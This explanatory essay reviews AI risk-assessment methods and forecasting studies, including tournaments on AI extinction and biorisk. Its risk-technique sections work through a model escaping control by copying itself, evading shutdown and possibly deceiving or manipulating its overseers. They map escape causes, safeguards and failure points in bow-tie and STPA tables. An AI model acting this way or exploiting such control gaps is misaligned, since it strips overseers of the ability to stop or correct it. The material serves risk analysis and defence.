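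That reasoning is only partly sound. Cross-impact analysis lets two events influence each other, which an ordinary Bayesian network does not allow. But in cross-impact analysis, experts consider events in pairs, so they can miss a danger that arises only when three conditions hold together. A Bayesian network can include such a danger. Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of how accurate cross-impact analysis is.

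The two reviews agree on the Delphi technique, but even for this method the evidence on long-term forecasts is thin. Koessler and Schuett found only one relevant study, in which a panel forecast the future of the American mental health profession over 30 years. The panel correctly predicted whether 14 of 18 scenarios would occur. A profession with a long history is much easier to forecast than a technology that does not exist yet.

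### One risk, four techniques

Suppose a company is about to train a very capable model and worries that the model might escape its control, for instance by copying itself to outside computers. The company would learn something different from each of four of the ten techniques.

**Scenario analysis** would show which futures make an escape more likely. The company picks a few driving forces and combines them. If it chose competition between developers and the strictness of regulation, it would get four futures:

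| | Strict regulation | Loose regulation |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong competition** | Developers hurry, but inspectors may catch weak safeguards | Developers cut testing short and give models more freedom to act |
| **Weak competition** | Developers have time to test, and outsiders check the results | Safety depends on each company's own caution |

An escape seems most likely in the top right. The company can then watch for signs that the world is moving that way, such as rivals shortening their tests, and prepare an emergency plan. The technique includes causes outside the company, which a study of its own computers would miss. But it gives no guidance on which forces to choose, and a different pair, such as the publication of model weights and the military use of AI, would produce four other futures. There is also little evidence that scenarios developed this way come true.

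In a **bow tie analysis**, assessors assume the escape happens and map its causes and consequences, along with the controls that could prevent it or limit the harm. Koessler and Schuett apply the method to a model that copies itself during or just after training.

| Causes | Preventive controls | Consequences | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has access to the training software or spare hardware | Isolation from outside networks | Copies evade the off switch | Physical access controls |
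| The model persuades someone to give it access | Approval by several people | Staff can't tell whether they have found every copy | Automatic detection of copies |
| | Access barriers for people as well as the model | Nobody notices | Incident response plans |

By following the lines from cause to consequence, the company may find a cause that no control addresses. It may also find that it has put all its effort into the left side of the diagram, preventing an escape, and has no plan for responding to one. The diagram is quick to draw and easy to show to managers, but it would also be useful to an attacker.

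Its weakness is that it leaves out interactions. In the example, the diagram shows access controls as two separate defences, one preventive and one a response. But if the model got out by defeating them, they may be of little use afterwards. This is another form of the common-cause failure that made the reactor study's probabilities hard to trust.

**System-theoretic process analysis** (STPA) looks at how the controls work together. Its starting assumption is that accidents can come from interactions between parts as well as from the failure of a part. The analyst lists the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws the system as a set of controllers, the actions they can take and the feedback they receive. In this case the controllers are engineers, managers and automatic monitors, and the feedback includes tests of the model during training. For each action,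 the analyst asks how it could be unsafe. Take the action of halting the training run:

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | The model behaves well in tests, so engineers see no reason to halt the run |
| Wrong in the circumstances | Engineers halt the run and shut down the monitoring with it, while a copy is running elsewhere |
| Too late | The alert reaches an engineer after the model has copied itself |
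| Ended too soon | Engineers restart the run before they have checked for other copies |

The bow tie showed "automatic detection of copies" as a single box. With STPA, the company has to work out who receives the alert, what that person believes about the model and how long a decision takes. The company then has to explain why each unsafe action might occur, and Koessler and Schuett point out that the model might deceive or manipulate the people and systems meant to control it. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), actions with the wrong timing or duration could be especially hard to prevent, because an AI system may act much faster than its human controllers.

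The analyst can turn each hazard into a requirement by reversing it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) does this for the hazard that a model becomes more capable than its safeguards can handle. The resulting requirement is that the safeguards must match the model's actual capabilities at all times. If they fall behind, the system must detect the gap and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model can do. A company can check whether it meets such a requirement without estimating any probability.

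STPA is slow to learn and apply, and there is no standard way of using it. Its inventors say it finds more causes than other techniques, but critics think it may find different causes rather than more. Koessler and Schuett therefore suggest starting with a bow tie and using STPA for the complex parts. STPA also produces a long list of unsafe actions without ranking them by importance. In aviation, *A Structured Framework for Prioritizing Unsafe Control Actions in STPA* (2025) prioritizes them with an adapted risk matrix.

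**A risk matrix** lets the company compare the escape with its other risks. It assigns a priority to each combination of severity and likelihood. The company might tie a rule to the top priority, for example that training can't start until the risk is lower.

Koessler and Schuett propose adapting an existing matrix for the social risks of AI, in which the "catastrophic" level includes a single death. An escape that killed millions would be rated the same as a fatal accident at work, so they would add a higher level called "global". They would also give severity more weight than likelihood. A global risk of medium likelihood could then rank first in priority, and a major risk of the highest likelihood second.

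The matrix adds a ranking and a decision, but no knowledge about how an escape would happen. It is only as reliable as its ratings of likelihood and severity, and the other three techniques help mainly with severity and safeguards. Koessler and Schuett would use the Delphi technique or cross-impact analysis to estimate likelihood, but they warn that the results may be highly speculative.

### What goes wrong in a risk matrix

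Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend risk matrices even though they describe several faults in them. One is that the levels on each axis are ordinal, which means that, like the scores in FMEA, they only put risks in order. Two lowest-priority risks therefore don't add up to one of the next priority.

Many organisations make this worse by multiplying the two levels. On a scale of 1 to 5, a global catastrophe of the lowest likelihood scores 5 × 1 = 5, the same as a trivial mishap that happens constantly. A moderate risk of moderate likelihood scores 3 × 3 = 9 and ranks above both. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), a radiotherapy report that used FMEA, says that multiplying ordinal ratings can give too much weight to intermediate ones, and that averaging them across several raters is not justified either.

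The result also changes when someone describes a risk in more detail. Suppose a company puts the yearly chance of an escape at 4%, and its matrix has one likelihood level for 1% to 10% and a lower one for 0.1% to 1%. If the staff split the escape into eight separate routes with a 0.5% chance each, all eight fall to the lower level, and the priority may drop although the danger is the same. The AI report card in the 2025 risk assessment framework can understate the total risk for a similar reason. Koessler and Schuett advise using the same level of detail for every risk, but a risk like "loss of control" has no natural unit of detail. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), such a risk may be a family of interacting scenarios with no dominant one, and simplified scores can lead people to stop asking questions too early.

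Finally, a matrix contains value judgements that its users may not notice. Someone had to decide how much financial damage is as bad as one death, and how to weigh severity against likelihood. An example in IEC 31010 gives more weight to likelihood, while Koessler and Schuett suggest giving more weight to severity for AI. The same escape could therefore have top priority in one matrix and not in the other, even if their users agreed about the facts. A company that uses a matrix should publish the scales and say who chose them.

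### Vulnerability in place of likelihood

When likelihood is too uncertain to rate, Koessler and Schuett suggest replacing it with vulnerability, meaning a weakness that leaves a system open to harm. The matrix then combines severity with low, medium or high vulnerability. The vulnerability rating depends mainly on whether controls exist and how well they work, which a company can learn from bow tie analysis and STPA. It can also reflect whether the threat is internal or external, whether anyone intends the harm, and how quickly the harm would occur.

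To assess the escape risk, the company would ask what would stop the model if it tried, without having to guess how likely an attempt is. Staff can investigate that question, and an outsider can check the answer. Koessler and Schuett describe this as an emerging approach to rare and highly uncertain risks.

Without likelihood, the matrix no longer distinguishes a plausible threat from a far-fetched one. Humanity is extremely vulnerable to a nearby exploding star, but that alone is no reason to put it at the top of the list. For AI, a company would have to decide which threats are plausible enough to include, and would therefore be judging likelihood implicitly. Combining the criteria into one score also brings back the problem of doing arithmetic with ordinal scales. Vulnerability is a good basis for deciding which safeguards to improve, but a poor one for comparing AI with other dangers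 or showing that a risk is below a probability limit.

### Capability tests and quantified scenarios

Koessler and Schuett stress that the ten techniques do not replace capability evaluations. In the bow tie, one cause of an escape was the model persuading someone to give it access. A workshop can suggest this possibility, but only a test of the model can provide evidence that it is persuasive enough. The vulnerability rating also requires such tests, because a barrier that stops one model may not stop a more capable one.

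In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) object that many companies test capabilities but treat the scores as if they measured risk. A score is an input to a risk estimate, but it leaves out who would misuse the model, which targets they would choose and what would happen next. They want developers to combine building scenarios that run step by step from a hazard to a harm with estimating the likelihood and severity of each step. Most researchers have kept these two activities separate.

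They don't cite Koessler and Schuett's review, but they would reinstate several techniques it rejected, including fault trees, event trees and FMEA. They particularly favour Bayesian networks and Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs a model thousands of times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges. Koessler and Schuett had excluded Monte Carlo simulation, with some justification, because it tends to neglect unlikely outcomes. In 10,000 runs, an outcome with a one in a million chance has only about a 1% chance of appearing at all. Analysts can make the computer sample rare outcomes more often, but they still have to supply the probabilities of those outcomes, which for an AI catastrophe would be guesses.

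The disagreement is about the purpose of numerical estimates. Touzet and colleagues accept that these are not necessarily more accurate than verbal ones, and that people give too much weight to figures that look precise. They still want numbers because analysts can use them to identify which step of a scenario AI affects most, and can compare each one with new evidence and revise it. For example, a test may show that a company's estimate of "2% to 10%" for a step is wrong, whereas the company could keep the word "unlikely" whatever the result.

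This is a strong argument for quantifying individual steps that a company can test, such as whether a model can find a flaw in a given kind of software. It is a weaker argument for quantifying the overall probability of catastrophe, which no test can check. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) also recommends Bayesian networks, but acknowledges that there may not be enough data to fill in a complex one, and that society has to decide which risk is intolerable because statistics can't settle it.

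Touzet and colleagues reproduce a scale by the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell that adds intermediate options. At level 0 an analyst only identifies the hazard. Level 1 adds the worst case, level 2 a plausible upper limit and level 3 a single best estimate. Level 4 gives a curve showing the probability of losses of each size, and level 5 gives several such curves, so that readers can see how far the experts disagree. A bow tie for an escaped model is at about level 0. A Delphi panel could bring the company's analysis to level 3 or above, but reporting only a level 3 estimate would omit the panel's most important finding, which is the spread of its members' estimates.

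They also question whether safety decisions should rest on probabilities alone. In the five industries they examined, safety rules combine probabilistic assessment with fixed requirements. For example, an airliner must be able to climb after losing an engine at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which certifies that submarines are watertight, does not accept probabilistic assessments for certification because nobody can verify them. Touzet and colleagues argue that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove these harms cannot occur.

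No developer can now provide such a proof for a frontier model. It is difficult to list every way a general-purpose model could fail, and Touzet and colleagues point out that nobody can directly test a real loss of control. They call for research into AI systems whose safety people can verify. Even then, a proof would apply to a mathematical description of the system, which could be wrong, as the Castle Bravo designers' description of their bomb was. But AI companies could apply the airliner's rule without waiting for a proof, by disabling one safeguard at a time and testing whether the others still contain the model.

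## Forecasting panels on AI extinction and AI-aided pandemics

Beard, Rowe and Fox found that most predictions about AI came from simple opinion surveys, and they wanted more careful ways of questioning people. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, has since run three large studies that attempt this. Each brought together subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. The experts know the field and the superforecasters are good at turning evidence into probabilities, so together they might do better than either group alone. But the superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that had answers within about two years, which are very different from the question of extinction by 2100.

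### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons and other dangers. They worked through 59 questions in four stages. In the first, each person made forecasts alone. In the second, superforecasters and experts joined separate online teams, and everyone could revise their forecasts. In the third, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for more debate and revision, and in the fourth, everyone could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). A Delphi panel also works in rounds, but its members usually exchange reasons through an organiser instead of arguing in teams.

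The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive reasoning and for accuracy. Accuracy is hard to reward when a question won't be resolved until 2100, and a correct forecast of human extinction could never be rewarded. The organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Each person also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and the people whose predictions came closest scored highest. The organisers hoped that someone who understands a subject well can predict what other careful people will conclude, but the method may also reward people who simply know how the group thinks.

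The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results for risks from all causes. The last row of the table covers AI alone, and its expert figure comes from the AI experts.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

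Catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity, and extinction meant a remaining population below 5,000. The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI, where the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. They disagreed least about nuclear war.

Superforecasters' median estimates were 2.13% for an AI catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction. In Seth Baum's formula, P₁ is therefore about 2%, and P₂, the chance that the catastrophe goes on to kill nearly everyone, is about 18%. This calculation is rough because the medians may come from different people. Participants with low estimates argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be extremely difficult, because millions live in remote places such as the Sahara and an AI trying to avoid being switched off would have no reason to hunt them down. Many also doubted that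 existing methods would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been wrong before. Those with higher estimates stressed how fast AI had improved and the possibility of an AI releasing an engineered pathogen.

Despite this gap, the groups had similar priorities. The organisers asked how people would divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, and both groups gave AI the largest share.

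### Why debate did not close the gap

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active and despite the bonuses. In *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander writes that the original plan was to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill to reach good shared predictions. He suspects that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was not enough.

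Participants' accounts partly support this. One complained that the organisers had spread the debate over 59 questions when it should have concentrated on a few, such as how suddenly AI might become much more capable than people. Another often waited more than a week for replies and had forgotten the subject by the time they came. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters.

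Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), who ran the tournament, offered a less flattering explanation in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They wrote that the result would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but less so if participants had looked for evidence that confirmed their views, as people may do when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. In support, the researchers found that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. This evidence covers only the worried camp, but sceptics may have been just as reluctant to change their forecasts, since their long-range forecasts faced no early test either.

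The experts' median of 3% may be higher than the median among all AI experts, because those who already worried about extinction were probably more willing to spend months discussing it. About 42% of the experts on the panel had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

People who were better at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of extinction. This supports the sceptics only if the score measures good judgement about the future. Superforecasters scored better mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, while superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting the experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a small community who often discuss forecasts with each other, which could explain their advantage.

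The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the organisers asked for a percentage and gave examples in percentages. When they asked for odds and gave examples in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for experts, who already had considered views, and for superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still be enough to explain much of the gap between the two groups.

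### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a more intensive study in April and May 2023 and published it in 2024 as *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. For this one, 22 people spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking by video. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The concerned group had 11 experts, whom the organisers found through effective altruists and staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Because the organisers chose people who strongly disagreed, the estimates show how two camps think but not how common either view is.

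Two groups, one concerned about AI risk and one sceptical of it, forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophes included extinction and any collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

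Even the fall to 20% was only partly due to the debate. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that, of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three credited the greater attention that policymakers and the public were paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the result. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, and each group could accurately summarise the other's arguments. The two groups also agreed on many points.

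| Question | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |
| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Severe harm in the last row means extinction, the loss of half the population, or human well-being below four out of ten. The sceptics therefore accepted that AI would become very powerful and could do enormous damage, but expected this to take centuries. They thought the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the fact that a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others when it arrived, as humans were to large mammals on most continents. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments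 with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

Readers of the institute's summary argued about that last difference. One thought that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records strongly suggests it is wrong too. Another replied that the concerned group had to argue this way, because anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why the future will be different. Both points have some merit, but the second explains the concerned group's reasoning without making long arguments more reliable.

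### Looking for a question that would settle it

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions with answers by 2030 that would change their estimates for 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the calculation with someone who starts at 25%. This person thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030, and would lower the estimate to 6.2% if it did and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. The average over both outcomes is the original estimate:

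0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A consistent forecaster can't expect new information to raise or lower their estimate on average, because they would already have adjusted the estimate to match. They can still expect to learn something from resolving a crux, and a crux is more informative when its possible answers lead to estimates that are further apart.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if such a finding were made, and the concerned group would become less worried if it were not. Yet the participants' figures implied that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

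Other questions mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group cared most about progress in research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and about AI systems seeking power in harmful ways. Progress on most AI capabilities and near-term economic effects are often debated, but learning how they turned out would have done little to change either group's view. This limits what anyone can learn about extinction from the forecasts that have since come true or failed.

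### Turning two camps into one number

Suppose an official wants a single figure from a concerned expert who says 25% and a sceptic who says 0.1%, roughly the medians at the start of the collaboration. The simple average is about 12.6%. Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, where the odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The odds for 25% are 1/3 and the odds for 0.1% are 1/999. Multiplying them and taking the square root gives:

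√(1/3 × 1/999) ≈ 0.0183

Converting back to a probability, 0.0183 ÷ 1.0183 is about 1.8%. The same two opinions have produced answers that differ sevenfold.

Small changes to the panel can also have large effects:

| Rule | 25% and 0.1% | 25%, 0.1% and 0.1% | 25% and 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 12.6% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| Median | 12.6% | 0.1% | 12.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | 0.7% | 0.18% |

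Inviting one more sceptic lowers the median more than a hundredfold. The median is a sensible choice when opinions cluster around a middle value, but when they split into two distant camps, it mostly depends on which camp has more members. When the sceptic's estimate falls from 0.1% to 0.001%, the simple average barely changes, but the geometric mean falls tenfold. This sensitivity is a serious weakness of the geometric mean because, as the public survey showed, people find it very hard to tell such small probabilities apart. A single estimate of zero would also make the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else thought.

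The simple average suits someone who believes that one camp is basically right but has no idea which, and so gives each a 50% chance. Ord and colleagues reasoned the same way about a safety argument that might be flawed. An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that if new evidence doubles every panelist's odds, the combined odds also double. It makes most sense when people understand a problem in roughly the same way and differ because of many small errors. The two camps in the collaboration had different ideas of how the world works, so the simple average seems easier to defend here, even though almost nobody on such a panel would believe 12.6%.

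The choice of averaging rule matters much less when forecasts are closer together. For the tournament's 3% and 0.38%, the simple average is 1.7% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.1%, a difference that would affect few decisions.

Combining estimates is most useful when people's errors are partly independent and tend to cancel out. When the organisers scored the tournament's short-run questions, the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. A panel that splits into camps for identifiable reasons should publish each camp's estimate and reasons, as the collaboration did, so that decision-makers can check whether the disagreement matters. If a safeguard is worth adopting whenever the risk is above 0.05%, both camps' estimates justify it and nobody needs a combined figure. If it is worth adopting only when the risk is above 5%, the simple average is over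 the threshold and the geometric mean is under it, so the decision depends on which rule is used to combine the estimates. An official who needs a single number, for instance to compare with a legal limit, should publish the rule and the separate estimates alongside it.

One sceptic in the collaboration thought the policy response should be the same whether there was a 1% or a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying. Another said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". People who disagree widely about a probability may still agree about what to do, and reporting a single figure hides both the disagreement and the agreement.

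### The chance of a human-caused epidemic

The institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, had a narrower scope. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated how this chance would change if large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could do certain things.

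The median expert put the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% under several hypothetical AI capabilities, including a model matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 3% at the lower estimate and about 14% at the higher one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's memo, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, also covers possible ways to reduce the risk. The experts considered a scenario in which AI companies kept their models proprietary and protected them against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders and customers. With both measures, the median estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the original figure. A government can act on this result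 more easily than on an extinction estimate because the result compares specific measures. However, the size of the reduction is an opinion, and nobody has measured it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, in which OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, appeared to match the virologists. A model had therefore probably reached that level before the study came out, though most participants had not expected this before 2030.

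Experts who had given 0.3% should not necessarily have moved to about 1.5%, as a literal reading would imply, because their conditional forecasts may have assumed other changes too. Someone asked in 2024 to imagine that a model had matched expert virologists might picture a distant year in which laboratory robots were common and many more people had the necessary skills. The capability arrived early, without those other changes. A model can also pass a written test without being much help to a beginner in the laboratory.

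The research group Active Site later tested this last point in a randomised trial of how access to LLMs affects people's ability to do laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts in biosecurity and virology to predict the results, and *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the superforecasters were more accurate. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. They thought this likelihood would double if a future trial found that AI made people five times as successful.

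The forecasters' estimates also moved much closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's estimates. In the tournament, forecasters had argued for months without this happening. Part of the change may have been conformity, since they saw the results and the estimates at the same time. But the trial also gave them a measurement to agree on, much as the ammonia analysts' estimates moved closer once they agreed on the length of a pipe.

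### How the forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute has now scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, a total that apparently counts each date separately. The clearest finding in its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* is that both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened on three tests of language models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

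| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

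Across all resolved questions, experts in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that present trends would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly.

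The institute also runs a continuing panel, LEAP, that collects forecasts about AI from experts, superforecasters and the public. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer and LEAP member Benjamin Todd (2026) compared some of the panel's forecasts with what happened. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months, that AI experts had underestimated it by less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

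Todd's forecasts were higher than most, but some were still much too low. In 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

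Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there have been none. AI's limited effect on the economy fits the sceptics' belief that the world changes slowly, although the speed of AI progress has favoured the concerned camp.

### Why a good record says little about extinction

The institute found that the correlation between participants' accuracy on events up to 2025 and their estimates of long-term risk to 2100 was close to zero for every danger it examined in the tournament. The more accurate forecasters therefore do not collectively support either side.

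There are too few independent tests to identify the better forecasters with much confidence. There were only 38 questions, and the AI questions mostly depend on the same underlying trend. Someone who misjudged that trend would get all four AI questions wrong, which is closer to one mistake than to four. The simple rule that nothing changes also scored well, but it would put the chance of extinction at zero, so its score doesn't show that it is a good guide to unprecedented events.

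The resolved questions also leave out most of what people disagree about. Both sides of the collaboration expected very powerful AI by 2100, but they disagreed about whether it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. A score on a mathematics test provides little evidence on any of these.

Still, the surprises in AI progress are some reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied gave a median of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100. Asked to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, they gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100. The same assumption raised the experts' estimate from 2% to 6%. By the superforecasters' own reasoning, a person who trusts them but now expects AGI much sooner than they did should therefore move to around 1%, and possibly higher if AGI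 arrives well before 2070. An estimate of 1% is about four times the superforecasters' original figure but still below the experts' estimates.

Human survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about which group was right about AI extinction. Superforecasters gave a 99.62% chance of avoiding it and experts gave 97%. The ratio of the two is 1.03, so an observer who had thought the groups equally likely to be right would end up about 51% confident in the superforecasters. Extinction would be much stronger evidence for the experts, but nobody would be left to use it. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. The answers will show much more about which group understands the pace of AI than about which understands its dangers.

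### Should such numbers inform policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not use extinction probabilities in their decisions. They accept that waiting for concrete evidence of an existential risk may mean waiting too long, but they point out that governments have to set priorities and do not, for example, spend much effort preparing for an alien invasion.

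An insurer can estimate a driver's risk by counting past accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from known physical laws. AI extinction has no comparable past cases and no such theory, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call putting a number on that judgement "pseudo-quantification" and object that it makes speculation look like measurement. They also doubt that a forecaster's good record makes these estimates more trustworthy, because the record comes from events that are common enough to score.

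The pseudonymous blogger titotal writes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction. But that estimate would describe present systems, and people are worried about future ones.

The institute's own results give this criticism considerable support. Two groups of thoughtful people worked together for eight weeks, and their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150. The wording experiment is an even bigger problem for anyone who wants to multiply a probability by the number of lives at stake, as Kent did for the colliders. For eight billion people, the public's 5% gives 400 million expected deaths and 1 in 15 million gives about 530, so a government could justify almost any budget by choosing how to phrase the question.

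Molly Hickman, who had worked on the tournament and the collaboration and was by then at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman (2024) argues that assigning probabilities to rare or unique events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. The best argument for this view is that governments can't avoid the judgement by refusing to write it down. A minister who decides against regulating AI has treated the risk as small enough to leave alone, and critics can examine "below 0.1%, for these reasons" much more easily than an unstated judgement. Unreliable estimates also aren't a reason for inaction, since the true risk could be higher or lower than estimated.

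Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that restricting people requires more justification than leaving them alone. This principle is reasonable for burdensome restrictions, such as a ban on publishing certain models. It is a much weaker objection to minor precautions or further research, which might be worthwhile even if the sceptics are right.

Officials can also ask experts for something other than a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) accepts that expert opinion may be the best evidence available, but recommends other ways of expressing uncertainty. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) For example, an expert who doesn't know whether the risk is 0.1% or 10% can give that range, which shows readers how little the expert claims to know.

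Much of the dispute is about putting an overall probability of extinction into a cost-benefit calculation, and the criticism of that use is convincing. It is weaker against the biological study's conditional questions, because officials can use the comparison between 1.5% and 0.4% even if both figures are somewhat too high or too low. They can also check parts of the reasoning, for example by sending test orders to DNA companies to see how many get past the screening, and then ask the panel to forecast again.

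## Expert panels and statistical models for AI-enabled cybercrime

Risk assessors have more evidence about cybercrime than about extinction, because attacks happen every day, victims and police record some of the losses, and researchers can test whether an AI model has skills useful to an attacker. In December 2025 the research organisation SaferAI combined scenarios, historical data, capability tests, a panel of experts, AI-simulated experts and a statistical model in a single assessment. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of how AI could increase losses from cyberattacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the choices behind them.

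The models measure harm in US dollars per year, and most of the scenarios fall far short of a catastrophe. SaferAI started with cybercrime because AI is already raising that risk and the harm is fairly easy to quantify. Its researchers believe the method would also work for biological weapons, large-scale manipulation and loss of control, but they have not tested it in depth on any of these.

### Choosing and building the scenarios

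The first of the method's six steps is to choose scenarios. SaferAI's lists of attackers, targets and types of attack could be combined in 560 ways. The researchers favoured combinations that were common in the past, and dropped near-duplicates and unrealistic cases, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. Nine scenarios remained, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers included two pairs of scenarios that differ only in the size of the target, to show whether AI lets attackers succeed against larger targets.

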